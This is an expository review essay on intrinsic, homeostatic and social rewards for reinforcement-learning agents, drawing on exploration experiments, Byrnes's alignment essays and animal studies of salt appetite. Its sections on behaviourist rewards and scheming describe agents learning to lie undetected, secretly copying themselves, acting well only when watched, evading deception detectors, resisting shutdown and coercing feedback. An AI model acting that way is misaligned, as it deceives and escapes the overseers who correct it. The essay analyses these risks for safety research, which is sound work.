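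Partway along the route, one action led into a region of 50 images with no reward. There, two of the three actions took participants to another of the 50 images at random, and the third always led out. The 57 participants included in the analysis spent more time in the region in the second half of the first search than in the first half. Those whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and their searches stayed the same length over the remaining four rounds. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal, the best available, also kept exploring the region.

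Ignorance of the route doesn't explain this well, because 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards redraw the whole path that led to the last image before the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to the participants' choices, and novelty seeking explained them better than surprise, information gain or no intrinsic reward. The novelty-seeking model predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The models had about 30 adjustable parameters, so the researchers treat the fit as a summary of behaviour, not proof of the mental processes behind it.

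The only downside of extra steps for the participants was the time they took, so the experiment can't show whether scarcity would have ended the wandering, as Belikov's proposal would predict. But it is evidence against assuming that a reward borrowed from biology will prevent distraction.

### Six rewards in 135 kinds of world

Gruaz and colleagues found that the best intrinsic reward depends on the world and the purpose. They generated small worlds of 100 states, made of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in some the agent's actions had random results. They compared six rewards, which were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment and two less common ones. Surprise measures prediction error by probability, so the agent gets more reward for transitions it thought were less likely.

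On average across 135 variants of these worlds, agents that sought information gain were best at finding every state and learning an accurate model, while agents that sought novelty were best at visiting all states evenly. This ranking could reverse with the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding every state when the states formed a single line, but among the worst when the line became a branching tree. Novelty seekers sometimes chose a known but rarely visited state over an untried action, and so missed whole branches.

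Agents rewarded for surprise settled in the random room once they had learned the rest. Agents rewarded for empowerment explored poorly everywhere. Such an agent assumes that any action in an unknown region is equally likely to lead anywhere, so it estimates its empowerment there as zero and stays where it has already been. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it a correct map from the start, it spent most of its time in the room with many exits. Empowerment may still be useful for gaining control in a known world, and *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tests agents that combine it with information gain by adding or multiplying the two.

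In the simulations' one change of environment, a reward appeared in a random place after 2,000 steps. When agents were told where it was, those that had sought information gain reached it fastest, because they had the best maps. Novelty seekers were fastest when the agents had to find it themselves, because they visited states evenly and so left none unchecked for long. In a world of 100 states, an agent that visits all of them equally returns to each about once every 100 steps, while a state visited once every 1,000 steps goes unchecked ten times as long. Once an agent that seeks information gain knows the world, it has little reward left to gain and drifts towards acting at random.

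More of Balloch's agents would also have discovered that the lava was safe if they had kept checking it. But if the lava had still been deadly, a novelty seeker would have kept returning to it.

A reward that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best result for every purpose and kind of world. This is the most useful finding for a designer who doesn't know in advance what purpose an agent will have or what kind of world it will face. But it is limited evidence of robustness, because Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of each agent's choices separately for each reward, purpose and kind of world. The agents also had perfect memory, and the layout of their world never changed.

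### Locked doors and survival games

Metoyer provides the closest comparison of task, homeostatic and novelty rewards. In a small grid world called DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the task reward, PPO agents solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Metoyer then added a reward for reducing three needs that grew slightly on every step: to see new views, to pick something up and to open or close a door. With this added reward, the agents succeeded in all 20 runs.

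The improvement came mostly from the choice of needs. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as those whose needs did, with a median of 283,424 steps to the first solution compared with 311,832. Their needs were in effect one-time rewards for getting the key and opening the door. A designer can set up such rewards only by knowing in advance that keys and doors matter, and in an open-ended setting the designer doesn't know this kind of thing.

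To test exploration more fairly, Metoyer kept only the need for new views and compared it with an ordinary novelty bonus. Metoyer trained the agents on an 8×8 grid and also tested them on a 16×16 grid.

| Bonus added to the task reward | Runs solved, 8×8 | Runs solved, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new views, growing slowly | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Need for new views, growing four times faster | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
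| Novelty | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Novelty did better on the original grid, but it had fewer than half as many successes on the larger one. Its lead there over the slowly growing need was small enough to be due to chance.

The same study shows a weakness in homeostatic rewards. Under the drive formula, an agent gains nothing by creating a need in order to relieve it. But when the needs grew quickly, at 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and it yielded far less reward than reaching the goal. In a second task, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all had stopped by the end.

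In another test, Metoyer gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. They solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Solving the task could still earn more reward, since the best routes to the goal earned at least 1.46 in total and need reduction could earn at most 0.75 in an episode. But the agents' choices stayed close to random and they never learned those routes, perhaps partly because an agent with no needs gets almost nothing for picking up the key and so loses the rewards that had guided it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs. A mathematical limit on what an agent can gain from an exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard learning algorithm will avoid it.

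Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, is closer to an open-ended setting than DoorKey, because players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink, sleep and fight in a new map each time. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one type of agent in Crafter on a hand-written reward and two on intrinsic rewards, one for novelty and one for visiting varied states. Each type had 13 runs of a million steps. The hand-written reward gave 1 point the first time the agent reached each achievement in an episode, such as making a tool. It also added 0.1 when the agent gained health and subtracted 0.1 when it lost health. The agent trained on this reward beat the other two on most measures of exploration and matched adult players on the average number of achievements per episode.

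Most of those measures count the same achievements as the hand-written reward, so the comparison favours that reward. The result shows how much an agent gains when somebody can write a good list of goals, but it is weak evidence about worlds where there is no such list. Even the better agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar performance.

Newer intrinsic rewards do better without a list. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise which later states belong to the same run as a given state and action. The agent gets more reward where this is harder for the model, so it seeks situations with hard-to-predict futures. In Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, it unlocked more achievements than agents with three established exploration rewards. No agent in the comparison received a task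 reward, so the size of the remaining gap with task-rewarded agents is unclear. Adding a noisy television to another environment didn't affect the agent's performance, because random pictures don't help the model match a state to its future.

Some survival games also use need-based rewards, although these don't always come from the drive formula. *ForageWorld*, a game in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), rewards the agent only while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half. Herds thin out locally, so the agent must leave a feeding place and come back later. Yoshida and colleagues regard need-based reward and curiosity as complementary, since curiosity can help an agent find the resources its body needs.

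None of these experiments uses a physical robot, and none compares all three kinds of reward in the same open-ended world, then changes that world and measures how well the agents recover. A direct test could train four agents in Crafter, rewarding one for achievements, one for meeting bodily needs, one for novelty, and one for both needs and novelty. Halfway through, the usual food could become poisonous and a new plant edible. Survival time would be a fairer score than achievements, though it would still favour the agents rewarded for meeting bodily needs.

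### Language models that choose the tasks

Ideas about what is worth learning can come from language models as well as biology. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find useful, so it can propose tasks directly. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent that explores Minecraft this way. A prompted language model chooses a sequence of tasks, and the system stores the code for verified skills to reuse later. Unlike a visit count, a language model can distinguish a better pickaxe, which gives access to more of the game, from another screen of random pixels.

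Putting goals into words may help people as well. Lidayan and colleagues analysed the speech of ten children playing Crafter and found that those who voiced goals more often also unlocked more achievements. The correlation was strong, at 0.8, but the sample was very small, and better players may have had more goals to talk about.

*Is this machine playing?* points out that methods for open-ended learning still rely on an engineered signal or generator to define progress. A language model's rating of how interesting a task is would be another such signal, and it too can become a proxy. The danger depends largely on what the system optimises. If the model only proposes a task, and the game determines whether the agent has completed it, the agent gains nothing from a high rating. But if the rating is the reward, the agent can learn to exploit weaknesses in the ratings, as language models already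 do with their graders. A search for the highest-rated tasks would have the same problem, and could produce tasks that sound interesting but are trivial or impossible.

Learning progress is a partial check on whether a task is worthwhile. An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 60% has learned something, while a rate stuck at 0% or 100% indicates that the task is impossible or has nothing left to teach. This check rules out some empty tasks but doesn't show that the rest are worthwhile. To find that out, people would have to rate a fresh sample of the chosen tasks at intervals, and the designer would have to revise or replace the judge when its ratings drifted from theirs. Ratings collected before the search began would be less informative, since a proxy tends to fail on the unusual cases that optimisation finds.

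### What wide exploration leaves out

Belikov defines an intrinsic reward as one that the agent computes only from what it observes during its lifetime. Such a reward is usable in any environment, but it would also be the same for two owners with opposite wishes. For example, if the owner on the food-and-water grid decides that a second agent should get half the food, the novelty of each square stays the same.

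Wide exploration can therefore make an agent better at whatever it ends up doing, including things that nobody wants. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' tests, a simulated humanoid that was supposed to explore a U-shaped maze learned to escape by jumping over the wall. None of the other exploration methods discovered this. The result is impressive in a simulator, but the same reward would favour a real robot climbing its safety fence. An agent rewarded for empowerment would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, if it could foresee the effect. Once it is off, all its actions have the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

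Designers often limit such effects by adding only a small intrinsic reward to a task reward. Metoyer multiplied the novelty bonus by 0.001, so 640 steps of completely new views would have added at most 0.64, while solving DoorKey in 20 steps gave about 0.97. A setting without listed tasks has no task reward to outweigh the bonus.

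## Social drives and rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Curiosity also differs from a reward for meals because it depends on what the agent is thinking. Two agents can open the same door at the same moment and get different rewards because only one of them predicted what was behind it. Someone who saw only their actions couldn't calculate either reward. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for lessons about future AI, bases an argument about safety on this difference.

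### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature is of this kind, including the scores that graders give a language model's answers. The drive formula seems to be behaviourist too, since a robot's battery level is part of the state of the world. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is one example, although Byrnes believes that it makes AI harder to align with human wishes.

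A behaviourist reward that is meant to punish lies in effect punishes only detected lies. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. Its overseers catch 90% of clumsy lies and 5% of careful ones, so on average a clumsy lie earns −7 points and a careful one earns +1.5. An agent that can't distinguish the two kinds, and tells both equally often, loses an average of 2.75 points per lie and learns to be honest, while an agent that can distinguish them learns to lie carefully. A more capable agent may therefore be less honest under the same reward.

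Byrnes expects the agent to apply this lesson in other situations. If it keeps getting rewarded for undetected rule-breaking, it may come to want much larger violations, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and computing power. It would still act cooperatively wherever people might catch it, a pattern researchers call *scheming*.

Developers could set traps that look like chances to escape and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes compares this to catching and punishing a prisoner after several escape attempts. The prisoner gets better at recognising bad opportunities but still wants to leave. Training might also favour "follow the rules" because it is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", but existing systems learn exceptions easily. In Pac-Man, they can learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

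The argument is theoretical and doesn't fully support Byrnes's conclusion that such rewards are "doomed". One commenter pointed out that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example above, catching just over 20% of careful lies would remove the incentive to tell them. The same commenter noted that seeking power is rewarded only if the benefits arrive within the period that training takes into account, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that people plan much further ahead than anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan. Byrnes revised the essay to accept that AI overseers of similar ability might stop an agent from developing far in this direction. But they would still miss some violations, so Byrnes maintains that the agent would break the rules if it were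 sure of getting away with it.

### How a thought could trigger a reward

People often refuse to do harm even when nobody could catch them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering a button that would destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens. If Byrnes pressed it, Byrnes's spouse would get a small bubble tea, and no one would ever know. Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, and that penalty doesn't depend on detection.

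It is hard to see how evolution could build such a reward. The brain forms its concepts during life, so the genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will mean "my friend is in pain". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a solution in four steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
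2. A predictor learns which thoughts accompany this signal and can then switch it on without anyone present. Fear works similarly when someone hears that there is a spider behind them.
3. The signal briefly interrupts attention to one's own body. Another predictor, which learned from the person's own feelings, now responds to how the other person seems to feel.
4. The brain converts this into reward. A friend's apparent pleasure feels good, and a friend's apparent pain feels bad.

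In Byrnes's account, the predictor in the second step learns only while real people are present. At other times it still responds to thoughts but doesn't change. So someone who cheats an absent friend without consequences doesn't gradually learn that the friend's feelings don't matter.

Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly optimistic about the shift of attention. But he describes the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where the signal for thinking of another person might be, and doesn't know which neurons would separate friends from enemies. The 2026 version of the paper still has "a sketch" in its title. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether reinforcement learning is the right description of the brain.

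### Too much updating or too little

The pause in learning is one answer to a more general dilemma. Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. If an agent keeps adjusting its desires to fit its reward, they will eventually fit the reward's mistakes too. For example, if the reward includes human feedback, a capable agent could threaten people into giving good feedback. If the adjustments stop, the agent keeps whatever desires it has at that point, while its knowledge and opportunities continue to grow.

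The food-and-water grid can illustrate both sides:

| Change | Desires keep updating | Desires stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The water moves out of the north-east corner | The agent learns that the dry corner is worthless | An agent that wants to be in the corner keeps going there |
| The feeder's sensor comes within reach | The agent learns to tap the sensor | An agent that wants meals keeps eating |

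Byrnes links goal misgeneralisation to a failure to update and specification gaming to updates that make things worse. Both can follow a distribution shift. Updating helps if the shift exposes a fault in what the agent learned to want, but does harm if the fault is in the reward. As another commenter observed, an agent can have both problems at once, so a moderate amount of updating is not necessarily safe.

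Machine-learning researchers often prevent overfitting by stopping training early, before a model starts to fit the noise in its data. This would work here only if the agent learned the intended goal before the flawed one. Byrnes suspects the order is often reversed. People get annoyed as soon as they notice someone has misled them, so "don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people".

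Pausing only some updates, as human compassion may do, is more promising but also has problems. If fear of spiders provides the signal that its own predictor learns from, a person can meet thousands of harmless spiders without becoming less afraid. An agent that understands its own training could also arrange for updates to be paused. Byrnes has never smoked, to avoid acquiring a desire for cigarettes. An AI could similarly avoid situations that would change its desires, which would protect bad desires as well as good ones.

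Fixed desires also have to cover situations nobody foresaw when those desires formed, a problem known as *concept extrapolation*. Suppose developers make "human flourishing" desirable to an AI and prevent any change to that desire. A new technology may later fit some of the AI's associations with the phrase and conflict with others. A person could imagine the result and notice how it feels, but an AI without similar reactions would have only its old associations to guide it. Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes, though he concedes that there is no crisp argument for this.

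### Sharing a partner's needs

Experiments on social drives have so far used much simpler agents. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated two agents, one with food and one without. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy became low with probability 0.1 per step and stayed low until the agent ate. On each step, the agent with food, called the possessor, either ate or passed food to its partner. Its reward was the reduction in this drive:

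$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The weight $w$ was 0.5 when the two agents' needs were coupled and 0 otherwise. Yoshida and Man also varied whether the possessor could observe its partner's energy and ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

| Observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely shares |
| Yes | No | Rarely shares |
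| No | Yes | Shares often, whatever the partner's energy |
| Yes | Yes | Shares more selectively, when the partner's energy is low |

The drive was about 3.00 for low energy and 0.05 for high. With coupling, passing food to a partner with low energy reduces the possessor's drive by half the difference, or 1.47. Missing a meal gives the possessor a 10% chance of becoming low on energy itself, which raises its drive by only 0.29 on average, so sharing is worthwhile. Without coupling, the possessor takes the same risk and gains nothing, which is why observing the partner's hunger made no difference by itself.

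The same pattern appeared in a corridor, where the possessor had to carry food to its partner, and in an open field, where both agents could move and sometimes became immobile. Yoshida and Man trained new agents for each setting, so the results show that coupling produces helping in several simple environments, but not that a trained helper would keep helping if its environment changed.

In that study, the simulator put the partner's true energy into the possessor's reward, so the reward was behaviourist in Byrnes's sense. A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), comes closer to a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The possessor learned to infer energy from its own expression, then applied the same inference to its partner's. This resembles Byrnes's third step,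 in which a predictor trained on one's own feelings responds to someone else's.

In the corridor, both agents survived for an average of about 2,150 steps when the partner's inferred drive counted towards the possessor's reward, and for 2,600 to 2,800 steps when the possessor could also use the partner's expression to choose its actions. When the possessor could only observe the partner, survival stayed below 400 steps. Surprisingly, basing the reward on an untrained, random inference of the partner's drive also extended survival, to between 1,100 and 1,650 steps on average, though with large variation. Some random inferences may have tracked the partner's needs by chance, but Yoshida and Man do not settle on an explanation.

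The method assumes that both agents express their needs in the same way, which is doubtful for a robot and a person. The inferred need is also only a proxy for the partner's actual need, so if the possessor could make its partner look content without feeding it, its reward would favour doing so. In these simulations the possessor could not do this, because the partner's expression depended only on its energy.

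*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) tested changed conditions more directly. The agent planned with hand-written rules instead of learning, and its concern for its partner, called coupling, had an adjustable weight $\lambda$. In a corridor, coupling led the agent to deliver food, which lowered its own final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. When Sanyal cut the coupling or gave the agent the wrong energy level for its partner, the agent stopped helping. The result that observation alone had no effect is less informative because, as Sanyal acknowledges, the partner's state could not affect this agent's choices without coupling.

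When living and moving used little energy, the agent helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1, but when they used more, it didn't help at any weight, even when its partner's need counted as much as its own. Sanyal attributes this to the energy and time available. In a one-step choice between eating and sharing, the agent shared only when the weight $\lambda$ was above about 0.91, so a designer who chose 0.5 because it worked in the corridor would get an agent that kept the food.

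### Copying human drives

The broader case for using animals as a model begins with evolution. Genes act far too slowly to control an animal's individual actions, so they have to influence a much more capable brain through what it finds rewarding. People may soon be in a similar position with AI. In 1991, Ackley and Littman simulated creatures that inherited one network that evaluated situations and another that learned actions from those evaluations. The simulated world provided no reward. In the first generations, many creatures learned to pursue things that harmed them, but selection gradually favoured those with better evaluations.

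Animals also have many specialised drives, such as hunger, fear and parental care, instead of a single desire to reproduce. This may be because a general measure of reproductive success would be too slow to learn from and too easy for the animal itself or other animals to exploit. If so, this adds some biological support to Pihlakas's case for giving an AI several limited goals.

Evolution's method is much less encouraging, because it took about 540 million years of trial and error from the first complex brains, and most vertebrate species die out within a million years. The animals alive today are the successes. Developers of a powerful AI may not be able to tolerate even one comparable failure.

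Byrnes relies on a narrower point, which is that some people really do care about others when there is nothing to gain. But in the proposed circuit, compassion and cruelty have the same source. Byrnes describes it with diagrams, which amount roughly to

$$r_{\text{social}} \approx a \, f \, p$$

Here $p$ is the pleasure or pain that the other person seems to feel, $a$ is how important the encounter seems, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pain ($p = -1$, $f = 1$) gives a negative reward, and an enemy's pain ($p = -1$, $f = -1$) gives a positive one. The formula also builds in partiality, since $f$ differs from person to person.

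Commenters on *Perils* pointed out that people have lived beside slaves for most of history without objecting, and that few people today object morally to eating meat. One argued that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain more good behaviour than compassion does. Byrnes largely agreed and replied that human kindness shows only that such motivation is possible, not that it is common.

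A designer could try to copy compassion without spite, for example by keeping $f$ positive for every human. This matters because Byrnes suggests that people come to see others as friends partly because good things happen when those others are around, so an AI might come to see the people who correct or restrict it as enemies. But removing one part safely requires knowing what the other parts do, and the social circuits are the least certain part of Byrnes's account.

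Rewarding or punishing thoughts also changes how an agent thinks. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a camper whose whole brain adjusts after any bad event to make that event less likely. The camper wakes to a scuttling sound, sees a huge spider, and becomes less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open their eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider. Byrnes suggests that real brains avoid this by training much of perception on accurate prediction rather than on the main reward signal.

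Penalising an AI for deceptive thoughts could fail similarly. If the agent gets a penalty whenever a detector recognises a plan to deceive, training favours both honest plans and deceptive plans that the detector can't recognise. A commenter on Byrnes's scheming essay made this objection, and Byrnes agreed that the argument against behaviourist rewards also applies to some rewards based on the agent's thoughts. Pausing updates to the detector would prevent it from learning to overlook deception, but the agent could still learn to think in ways that the detector misses. Compassion has the same weakness, since people can avoid its discomfort by not thinking about those they harm.

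The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked how human-like safe motivations need to be. An AI that would accept correction and leave people in control might be safe without feeling anything like human sympathy, and an AI with the full set of human motivations would also have spite and favouritism. One commenter would rather give power to a being with the morality that the language model Claude Opus has absorbed from human culture than to a randomly chosen person. Byrnes accepts that language models are basically fine as people use them today and credits this mainly to imitation of human text, but expects imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

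A more fundamental objection is that any reward that comes down to a single number, however designed, is a proxy and so won't stay safe under heavy optimisation. This is too strong as a universal claim, because in some of Neth's examples the proxy and the true objective peak at the same point. But it is a reasonable default for rewards that try to capture human welfare, including those with a biological origin. Human kindness is only limited evidence against this objection, because most people need others to survive, can't rewrite their own brains and have never had the power to take over the world. Their social drives have therefore rarely faced the kind of optimisation that would test them.

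## What animals show about motivation in new conditions

Hunger, thirst and salt appetite are much easier to test than compassion, because an experimenter can change an animal's bodily needs overnight. In the clearest such test, experimenters gave rats a need they had never had and checked whether their preferences changed before they could learn.

### A lever that predicted salt water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber with metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound just before a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. Rats find this water disgusting, as it is about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The squirts came whatever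 the rat did. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

The rats had never been short of salt, because laboratory food contains plenty of it. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with two drugs that imitate the signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day the levers came out again, without any squirts.

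The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change and they still ignored the third lever, so general excitement can't explain the result. When the salt squirts resumed later that day, the rats now liked the taste, but the lever became no more attractive. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

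The study used only twelve rats, but the effect was large and appeared in essentially all of them. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have contributed to the effect, because the rats had already learned from it that a metal lever can be attractive.

### Two ways to revalue a cue at once

An agent that stored only a value for each cue would fail this test. After fifty disgusting squirts, it would have a negative value for the salt lever, and only new experience could change that. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that such a value doesn't record which outcome the cue predicts. A cue for salt and a cue for an electric shock might both have a value of −1, and the agent would not know which to revise when it ran short of salt. The rats must have stored the fact that the lever predicts a salty taste separately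 from how unpleasant the taste had been.

One proposal is to adjust a cue's value according to current need. The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue's attraction depends on the animal's internal state, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this idea into a formula:

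$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the cue's current pull, $r_t$ is the learned reward and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of what follows. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 when the body is in the same state as during training, and it rises as the relevant need grows. Either $\kappa$ multiplies the learned reward ($\tilde r = \kappa r_t$) or $\log \kappa$ is added to it ($\tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$).

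Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and the shortage raises $\kappa$ to 5. Multiplication gives −6.5, which makes the lever even more repulsive. Addition gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the lever becomes attractive. If a milder shortage raises $\kappa$ only to 2, addition gives −0.61, and the rat would still avoid the lever, though less strongly. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for cases such as growing hunger, where food becomes more valuable but was never unpleasant.

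They also considered multiplying by a negative number, but this would reverse the order of similar outcomes. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 gives the most disgusting one the highest value. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order.

Recordings from the ventral pallidum, an output region for much of the brain's reward circuitry, fit the formula. In rats with normal salt levels, neurons there fired strongly at a sound that predicted sugar but not at one that predicted salt. When the rats were short of salt for the first time, and before they had tasted it again, the neurons fired at least as much at the salt sound as at the sugar sound.

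The formula works only if $\kappa$ is large for salt cues and close to 1 for everything else, but nothing in the formula determines these values. A researcher can therefore choose a $\kappa$ to fit almost any result after seeing it. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped write the formula, accept that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a more explicit mechanism. The agent learns a separate value $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and combines them using its current needs $m_i$ as weights:

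$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

If each lever predicts one unit of its own substance, the calculation might look like this:

| Condition | Weight on salt | Weight on sugar | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Short of salt | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The stored predictions don't change between the two rows. In the modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues, each module learned how much an outcome would reduce its drive. Here each value is only the amount of a substance to expect, and the agent takes its need into account when it chooses.

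Like the drive formula, this covers only the needs the designer has listed. An agent with separate values for calories and water, but none for salt, would have nothing to reweight in a salt shortage.

Changing needs can also make the stored values less accurate. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, simulated an agent whose priorities alternated between two juices. Some learning rules estimate future reward by assuming that the agent will keep behaving as it does now. Under such a rule, the agent's estimates for the first juice deteriorated while it pursued the second, because it kept choosing actions that led away from the first. On the food-and-water grid, a long period of thirst could similarly lower the estimated food value of squares near the food. The juice estimates stayed stable under Mahajan and Seymour's alternative rule, which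 penalizes departures from a default way of acting.

The rats may not need much general intelligence to revalue salt. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with flexible thought, could still revalue what they had learned about salt. This suggests older brain structures can do it, which makes a simple mechanism like reweighting more plausible.

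### Dopamine and the appetite for salt

Dopamine neurons also respond differently to salt when the body needs it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that these neurons in rats were normally less active than at rest when the animals tasted a salty solution. When the rats were short of salt, the same taste produced peaks in activity larger than those the researchers had earlier seen with sugar.

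The evidence on cues is less clear. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Cone and colleagues trained rats to associate a cue with salt and measured dopamine responses to both. Some rats were short of salt during training, some during the test and some during both.

| Salt level in training | Salt level in the test | Dopamine response |
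|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | To the cue |
| Normal | Low | To the salt itself |
| Low | Normal | To neither |
| Normal | Normal | To neither |

The standard prediction error doesn't depend on the state of the body, so it predicts the same response in all four groups. Van Swieten and Bogacz therefore multiply it by the motivation $m$, which is the difference between the desired and the current level of salt:

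$$\delta = m\,(r - V)$$

In their model, the estimate $V$ changes in proportion to $m\delta$, and so to $m^2$. They set $m$ to 0.2 for rats with nearly normal salt levels and 2 for depleted rats, so the depleted rats learn 100 times as fast. The model reproduces the second row of the table because rats with nearly normal salt levels learn almost nothing about the cue.

That row is hard to reconcile with the lever experiment, in which rats that had trained with normal salt levels responded to the cue at once. The disgusting squirts may have given those rats a strong reason to learn what the lever predicted, which a milder solution might not do. The two experiments also measured different things, one dopamine and the other mainly behaviour. But Robinson and Berridge also examined a marker of recent neural activity in separate rats. In salt-deprived rats that saw the lever, it was more than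 450% above its normal level in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. An experiment that varied the strength of the solution and recorded both dopamine and behaviour could help settle the question.

There is some preliminary evidence that dopamine neurons distinguish between types of reward, as Millidge and colleagues' model requires. The group reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. The responses of seven depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. Most neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the two types.

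### When rats fail to adjust

Rats don't revalue everything this quickly. In some experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt and then became short of salt didn't perform the action more until they had tasted salt in that state. Other studies found an immediate increase, particularly when the rats pressed a lever that was itself a distinctive cue for salt.

Dayan and Berridge also describe a 1952 experiment in which thirsty rats learned to find water in a maze that had food elsewhere. When the rats were later hungry, they kept going to the water and switched only after they had eaten the food while hungry. After long training, animals may also keep working for a food that has become worthless to them.

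A common explanation is that long practice turns behaviour into habit, which depends on stored values. Dayan and Berridge suggest instead that the animal still predicts an outcome, but that its prediction becomes less specific with practice. If an animal expects "something tasty" rather than "watermelon", learning that watermelon makes it ill won't put it off. In either case, an animal with context-sensitive needs can still be slow to relearn.

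### Beetles, bottles and wet-looking roads

The salt shortage was new to the laboratory rats but not to their ancestors. Robinson and Berridge note that wild animals often run short of salt. They mention reports of Kenyan elephants that follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a cave where they once chewed salty rock. Other changes are new to an entire species.

In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, beetles found two within half an hour. The males stayed on the bottles until somebody removed them. Ants attacked one male as it tried to mate, and a dead male covered in ants lay nearby.

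Mayflies make a similar mistake with roads. They find water partly by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that dry asphalt reflects such light too, sometimes more strongly than water. Mayflies mated above roads near a stream in Hungary and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs could not survive. Shiny black plastic sheets, which also polarise light strongly, attracted the mayflies.

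Biologists call a cue that attracts an animal more than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*. An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals prefer, or at least don't avoid, even though they do worse there. In both cases the animal's internal state may be normal. The beetle is ready to mate, and the mayfly is ready to lay eggs. Adjusting the value of a cue to current need would not correct the beetle's mistake, because whenever it was more attracted to females it would also be more attracted to bottles.

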